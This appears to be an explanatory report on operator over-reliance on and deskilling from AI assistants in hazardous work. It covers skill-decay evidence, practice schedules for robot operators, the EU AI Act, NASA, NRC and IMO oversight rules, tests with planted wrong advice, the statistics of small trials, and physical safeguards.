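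Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were similar, roughly one in 17 had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would have found three months earlier.

There are good reasons to doubt that loss of skill explains the lower detection rate. The centres carried out 74% more colonoscopies in the later period, 1,382 in total with and without the software, and doctors under that much pressure might miss more whatever tools they had. Even with the software, the detection rate was only 25.3%, below the earlier unaided rate. If the software helped at all, something else probably changed as well, perhaps the patients or the workload. The study was observational and had no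 comparison centres that never adopted the software, so it can't separate these causes.

Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. After some weeks of seeing coloured boxes on the screen, they may have searched less actively when the boxes were absent. They could recover from that within days, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. Testing them again after a month without the software would help to show which had happened.

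In some ways, the doctor's work resembles remote inspection. In both, an expert watches live video, steers the camera and decides whether a patch of surface is abnormal, while software marks likely places. But the doctor is in the room with the patient, has no delay and examines several people a day, whereas an operator may meet a serious fault once a year. The pilots, like remote operators, spend long periods supervising, but they can feel the aircraft move and airlines retrain them regularly. Their results show how much skill survives with that retraining, so operators who get none could do worse.

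In their 1998 review of earlier studies, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur and colleagues found that average performance fell by about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. The average person then did worse than about 92% of people had at the end of their training. Mental tasks suffered more than physical ones, which fits what Casner and colleagues observed. Many of the people in such studies had only just learned the task, so experts may keep their skills longer.

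### A practice schedule for one control room

Suppose six operators run inspection and repair robots at a nuclear site, and each works 160 twelve-hour shifts a year. Their assistant diagnoses faults and steers the robots' arms. Before using it, each operator completes a standard set of simulator tasks unaided. The colonoscopy researchers could detect a decline only because they had results from before the software arrived. Without such a baseline, a poor score two years later could mean that an operator had got worse or had always performed poorly.

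| Practice | How often | What rests on evidence | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple, reversible job done by hand | 20 minutes each shift | AutoCAMS students kept improving at manual control if their assistant left it to them | The length and frequency |
| Own diagnosis written down before the assistant's appears | One fault each shift, about 5 minutes | Choosing first reduced over-reliance in the meal experiment | That it also preserves skill, and that it works in a control room |
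| Simulator session that may contain an unannounced failure | 90 minutes each month | Seeing failures increases checking, but mainly for the function that failed | The interval, and whether the effect lasts a month |
| Drill with the assistant switched off | 3 hours each quarter | Skills fade without use, and pilots' mental skills seem to fade most | The interval, length and content |
| Repeat of the unaided baseline test | Every 6 months | None directly | All of it |

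The first four rows add up to about 97 hours a year for each operator, or 5% of working time. More than half of that is the manual work, which still gets a job done, only more slowly. Bainbridge (1983) similarly suggested that process plant operators should control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. She had no experiment to show how short the period could be, and there is still very little evidence on this.

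Operators know the monthly session takes place in a simulator, so they will look for tricks. For this reason, only eight of the 12 sessions contain a failure, and the instructor doesn't announce which. Over the year, the failures include wrong diagnoses, missed alarms and wrong movements. After each session, the instructor goes through the readings that would have exposed any failure and reminds the operator how rarely the real assistant fails.

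The results are useful for assessing the team as a whole but are too imprecise to rank its members. An operator who catches six of the eight failures might have a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 97%. If most of the team miss the same failure, the cause is more likely to be the display than carelessness.

The quarterly drill starts in the middle of a job, with the arm holding a load. The instructor switches the assistant off, and the operator has to make the arm safe, describe the state of the equipment, diagnose a fault and then finish or abandon the job by hand. An operator who does badly gets half an hour with the displays and then tries a similar fault. If the second attempt goes well, the operator had probably lost track of the situation, but if it goes just as badly, the operator's skills probably need work. The test is rough because the second attempt also benefits from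 practice on the first.

One drill a year also includes a lost connection, with the robot's software working alone for ten minutes before the operator returns. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that operators in this position need a record of what the software did, with its uncertain decisions marked, which they can review and override. The instructor can plant one bad decision in the record, such as a route that relied on an old radiation reading. An operator who accepts control without finding it learns to check the record more carefully.

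### When manual practice is risky or pointless

Regular manual practice can prevent more collisions than it causes, though managers may object that it endangers equipment the assistant would have protected. In the six-person control room, operators do 960 short manual jobs a year. Suppose the chance of a collision on each job is one in 10,000 by hand and one in 50,000 with the assistant. The practice then causes about 0.08 extra collisions a year. Suppose also that the assistant stops working during a difficult task four times a year, and that regular practice lowers the chance of a collision each time from 10% to 5%. The practice then prevents 0.2 collisions a year.

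If the assistant fails only once a year, the same practice prevents 0.05 collisions and causes 0.08, so the managers are right. All these figures are invented, and a real site would struggle to estimate the benefit of practice. But the example shows that whether practice prevents more collisions than it causes depends on how often people have to take over. The choice of job also matters, because driving a robot down an empty corridor carries much less risk than cutting a pipe. Operators can practise cutting on a mock-up or in a simulator. A simulator adds no risk to the plant, but the skill carries over only if the simulator behaves enough like the real equipment.

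Some tasks are beyond any person, so rehearsing them without the software would be a waste of time. Nobody can check thousands of spacecraft measurements every second, as the Orion software does. Operators should instead practise what they would do if the software stopped, because those skills can fade too. They might need to notice that it has stopped, put the equipment into a safe state, keep a few essential readings within limits and call for help.

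When an operator could not bring the system to a safe state in time, the designer needs a second automatic system as the backup, instead of relying on the operator.

This problem is harder for an isolated crew, because the fault that matters may be one that nobody thought to simulate. Bainbridge argued that because trainers can't simulate unknown faults, they should teach general strategies instead of responses to particular faults. For a crew on the way to Mars, that might mean practising how to isolate part of a system, take an independent measurement and make one change at a time. The crew could practise on board using old telemetry, with the assistant turned off, but it's unclear whether this would help with a completely new fault.

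## What do regulators require, and how can a system be tested for over-reliance?

A company that runs hazardous equipment may have to convince a regulator that its operators can catch an AI assistant's mistakes. The documents that apply are not equally binding. A law binds everyone it covers, while a technical standard is binding only if a law, licence or contract makes it so. Guidance describes what a regulator expects, but developers can usually meet the same aim in another way.

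The documents also differ in what they require of developers. A developer can meet some requirements by putting a trained person at a screen with a stop button, but others would require measuring whether that person notices wrong advice and recovers from it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is binding law, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. The provider, the company that develops a high-risk AI system, must enable the people who oversee it to understand its limits, detect anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system in a safe state. Finally, the provider must enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

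Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard against it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Over-reliance depends on both, because the provider designs the display and the deployer decides how many machines each operator watches and how often operators practise.

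Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems for compliance with the Act's requirements, including those in Article 14, but neither article specifies a method. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well oversight works. A checklist could confirm that there is a stop button and that the manual warns about automation bias. The system in the first AutoCAMS experiment would probably have passed such a checklist, since the students using it had heard a warning and could reject any diagnosis, yet many still followed the wrong one.

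Many robots in hazardous places will fall outside Article 14 because it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Annex I lists product types that already have their own safety laws. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply to Section B products, and Article 14 is not one of them.

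EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says that manufacturers of machinery that uses AI should no longer need separate assessments under the AI Act and the machinery rules. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, says the Commission still has to adopt further rules to protect people's health and safety around these machines. Those rules could include a requirement similar to Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight.

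An inspection robot in a converter hall would therefore probably count as machinery and fall outside Article 14. Software that advises its operator how to switch a live grid could count as a safety component in electricity supply, in which case Article 14 would apply. The amended Act defines "safety component" more narrowly, and SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that functions which only assist users are not automatically high-risk if their failure does not endanger health or safety. The narrower definition is unlikely to exempt an assistant that diagnoses gas leaks, because wrong advice about a leak can kill someone.

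According to the European Parliament, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date applies to products still in Section A, such as equipment for explosive atmospheres.

### Spacecraft and nuclear plants

NASA sets requirements for its own programmes and their contractors. Its human-rating rules require crewed spacecraft to let the crew override automation, unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe. NASA-STD-3001, its technical standard for human spaceflight, also requires repeated testing with people during design. This goes further than requiring a stop button, because someone has to watch people use the system. But a programme could do all its testing with an assistant that is always right, as in the trials of Daphne-AT, and would then learn nothing about how crews respond to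 wrong advice.

Only laws, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations, licences and orders are binding in US nuclear regulation, according to the disclaimer in O'Hara and Higgins' review. The NRC's human-factors guidance is therefore not binding, but under it NRC reviewers should look for *integrated system validation*, in which operating crews work through realistic simulator scenarios, including equipment failures. Of the documents compared here, this guidance comes closest to recommending the evidence needed to test for over-reliance.

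A validation test may still miss over-reliance if equipment fails but the assistant keeps working. A scenario in which only a valve sticks, for example, would have the same gap as the nuclear experiment by Jamieson and Skraaning. O'Hara and Higgins give several reasons why automated plants still need operators, including events that designers did not foresee and failures of the automation itself. A validation without automation failures does not test how operators handle such failures. The gap could matter more in small modular reactors, whose designers plan to reduce staff by automating more of the work. The NRC has identified smaller crews as a potential safety issue.

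In the UK, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Environment Agency have piloted a *regulatory sandbox* for AI, in which regulators and companies discuss a proposed technology before anyone applies to use it. Robotics for decommissioning was one of the uses they considered. These discussions can establish what evidence a safety case needs, but someone still has to collect that evidence from operators.

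### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July but is voluntary. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026).

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) is more specific about remote operation than Article 14. It recommends a simple, immediate override that is independent of the system it overrides. Only one location should be able to control the ship at a time, and both the ship and the remote centre should show which one has control. Operators should have ample time and enough information to establish situation awareness before they take control. They should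 also be "able and prepared to take over" automated functions at any time, without risk to the task. This is very demanding, given how slowly people responded after an interruption in the offshore vessel experiment.

Under the code, developers should also submit a test plan that includes incorrect inputs, system faults and fallback states. Simulations should not replace full-scale tests, and remote operators should take part in realistic validation before the system is certified. Such tests might well have revealed that the Royal Majesty's autopilot accepted positions marked as invalid. But the fault tests check how the system reacts, and operators take part in validation to confirm that the system is practical and sound to use. A developer could do both without measuring whether an operator notices a believable but false position.

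| Document | Status | Can a person intervene? | Are there tests with operators? | Do the tests have to include wrong advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Binding law, applies from December 2027 | Required | No test named | No |
| NASA's rules and standard | Binding on its programmes | Required | Required during design | Not specifically |
| NRC review guidance | Guidance | Expected | Expected, in a simulator | Not specifically |
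| MASS Code | Voluntary | Recommended | Recommended before certification | Not specifically |

### A test that would supply the evidence

A developer can collect the missing evidence before any rule requires it. Suppose a company runs pumping stations from several control rooms and wants to introduce an assistant that diagnoses faults. The company's operators first deal with a set of simulated faults unaided. They then work with the assistant for several sessions in which its advice is correct, so that they form the habits they would form at work. In a later session, the assistant gives a plausible but wrong diagnosis without warning. In another, the testers withdraw it halfway through a fault.

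Testers should present the same fault to three groups of operators, one working unaided, one given correct advice and one given wrong advice. Otherwise, they can't tell whether operators failed because of the assistant or because the fault was hard. Such a comparison in the first AutoCAMS experiment suggests that wrong advice raised the share of misdiagnoses by about 36 percentage points.

The test also needs some correct advice that looks odd at first. Without it, an operator who rejects everything surprising would get a perfect score.

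The test conditions should resemble the real job. *Human-Autonomy Teams* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2025) identifies factors that could affect the remote operators of automated vehicles, including delay, unreliable connections, switching between tasks and the number of vehicles per operator. The pumping company could test its operators with and without a delayed link, a second task and a night shift. Testing all eight combinations, with 30 operators in each, would take 240 people.

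A smaller test could compare ordinary conditions with the hardest combination of conditions that operators are likely to meet. That combination isn't always obvious. Tired students in an AutoCAMS experiment, for example, checked the assistant more carefully. A small pilot could help to find the hardest combination. The company should repeat the test if it later gives each operator more stations to watch. The MASS Code similarly suggests a review when a centre approved to control one ship takes on a second.

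The participants should be the people who will use the assistant, including those with the least recent practice, rather than the engineers who built it. Most of the test has to run in a simulator, because planting wrong advice on live equipment would be reckless. Some runs should also use a physical mock-up with the real cameras and network. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot for grasping space debris whose requirements seemed satisfactory in simulation until tests on hardware revealed limitations.

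After six months of normal use, the operators repeat the unaided tasks and face a different wrong diagnosis. If possible, some of their colleagues continue without the assistant for those months and take the same tests. Without this comparison, the effects of a heavier workload or a change of equipment could be mistaken for lost skill. Operators who remember the first test may be on their guard, so they will probably look more careful in the second than they are at work.

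### What to measure

The company should define its measures and set a pass mark for each before the test starts.

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Commission errors | Share of wrong advice that operators act on | It looks good if operators reject most advice, right or wrong |
| Detection time | Time from the first contradictory evidence on the screen until the operator reports or acts on the problem | Averages can leave out people who never notice |
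| Recovery time | Time from detection until the equipment is in a safe state | A quick response may be the wrong one |
| Return-to-manual performance | Results after the assistant is gone, compared with the same operator's unaided results before it arrived | Practice, or a change in the work, can hide or imitate lost skill |

Suppose a pump is overheating and the assistant attributes the high temperature reading to a faulty sensor. A flow reading that contradicts this appears on the screen, and the operator reports the mistake 45 seconds later. Stopping the pump safely takes another 120 seconds. If the pump seizes 150 seconds after the flow reading appears, the operator has failed despite noticing the error, because detection and recovery together take 165 seconds. Testers should also record when the flow changed at the pump, since an operator may respond promptly to a reading that arrived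 late.

If three out of ten operators never notice the wrong diagnosis, an average detection time of 45 seconds for the other seven is misleading. The company should report the three misses alongside the average.

Suppose a test of return-to-manual performance finds that operators kept the flow within limits 90% of the time before they got the assistant, and 81% of the time without it six months later. If colleagues who never had the assistant fell from 90% to 87% over the same period, the assistant probably accounts for about six of the nine percentage points lost.

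Such a test is expensive, and a company does not have to run it for every assistant. Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of its use. An assistant that only points a camera may need little more than a usability trial, whereas one that recommends when to vent a tank should get the full test.

### What 30 successes can show

Suppose 30 operators each face one wrong diagnosis and all of them catch it. Let m be the true chance that an operator misses such an error. The chance of 30 successes is (1 − m)³⁰, and the 95% upper limit is the value of m that makes this 5%:

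(1 − m)³⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

If all 30 operators catch the error, the result is still consistent with a miss rate of nearly 10%. If one operator misses it, the upper limit rises to about 15%. Showing that the miss rate is below 5% would take 59 operators with no misses, and showing that it is below 1% would take 299.

The trials also have to be independent. If a company gives six operators five wrong diagnoses each, the 30 trials are not independent, because someone who catches the first error will be looking for the second, and a careful operator may catch all five. In the extreme case, where each person always responds the same way, the company has only six independent results and the upper limit is 39%. Small companies could pool their results if they use the same assistant and displays in similar work.

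Testers can plant wrong advice, so they don't have to wait for a real error from an assistant that is wrong once in 1,000 times. However, they can plant only the errors they have thought of. The 10% limit applies to errors like the ones in the test, and operators may be much more likely to miss an unfamiliar one.

### Safeguards that do not depend on noticing

If the assistant gives 5,000 diagnoses a year and one in 1,000 is wrong, operators receive five wrong diagnoses a year. If they miss 10% of these, which the perfect score can't practically rule out, one goes unnoticed every two years on average. That may be tolerable if the result is a wasted repair, but not if it is a burst tank of toxic gas.

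A physical safeguard can prevent harm even when both the assistant and the operator are wrong. A relief valve opens because the pressure in the tank pushes it open, whatever the assistant or operator has concluded. A mechanical stop limits how far a robot arm can reach, and a slipping clutch limits how hard it can push. If a tank would burst about once every two years without a relief valve, adding one that fails once in every 100 times it is needed would reduce that to about once every 200 years, provided the valve's failures are unrelated to the assistant's and operator's errors.

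That calculation depends on the layers of protection being independent. An automatic shut-off that uses the same pressure sensor as the assistant may fail just when the assistant gives wrong advice. A power cut could disable both the assistant and an electric shut-off valve, whereas a spring-loaded valve could still close. The IMO code recommends that designers provide independent layers of protection in proportion to the risk and consider events that affect several systems at once.

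Software fallbacks are useful, but they don't replace physical protection. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone that inspects underground mines and, if it loses its signal, retraces its path and lands. The hazards include hitting the mine's equipment and, at worst, causing a fire or explosion. If the software misjudged the distance to a wall, a cage around the propellers could still soften the collision.

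Physical safeguards have faults too. Relief valves can stick, so they need regular tests. A mechanical stop in the wrong place may prevent an arm from reaching the valve it has to close.

Because a safeguard lowers L, the loss from an undetected error, operators may reasonably check the assistant less. If they then missed 40% of wrong diagnoses instead of 10%, the tank would burst about once in 50 years. That is still far better than once in two years, but four times as often as the first calculation suggested. Operators in the test should therefore have the same safeguards they will have at work, and know about them.
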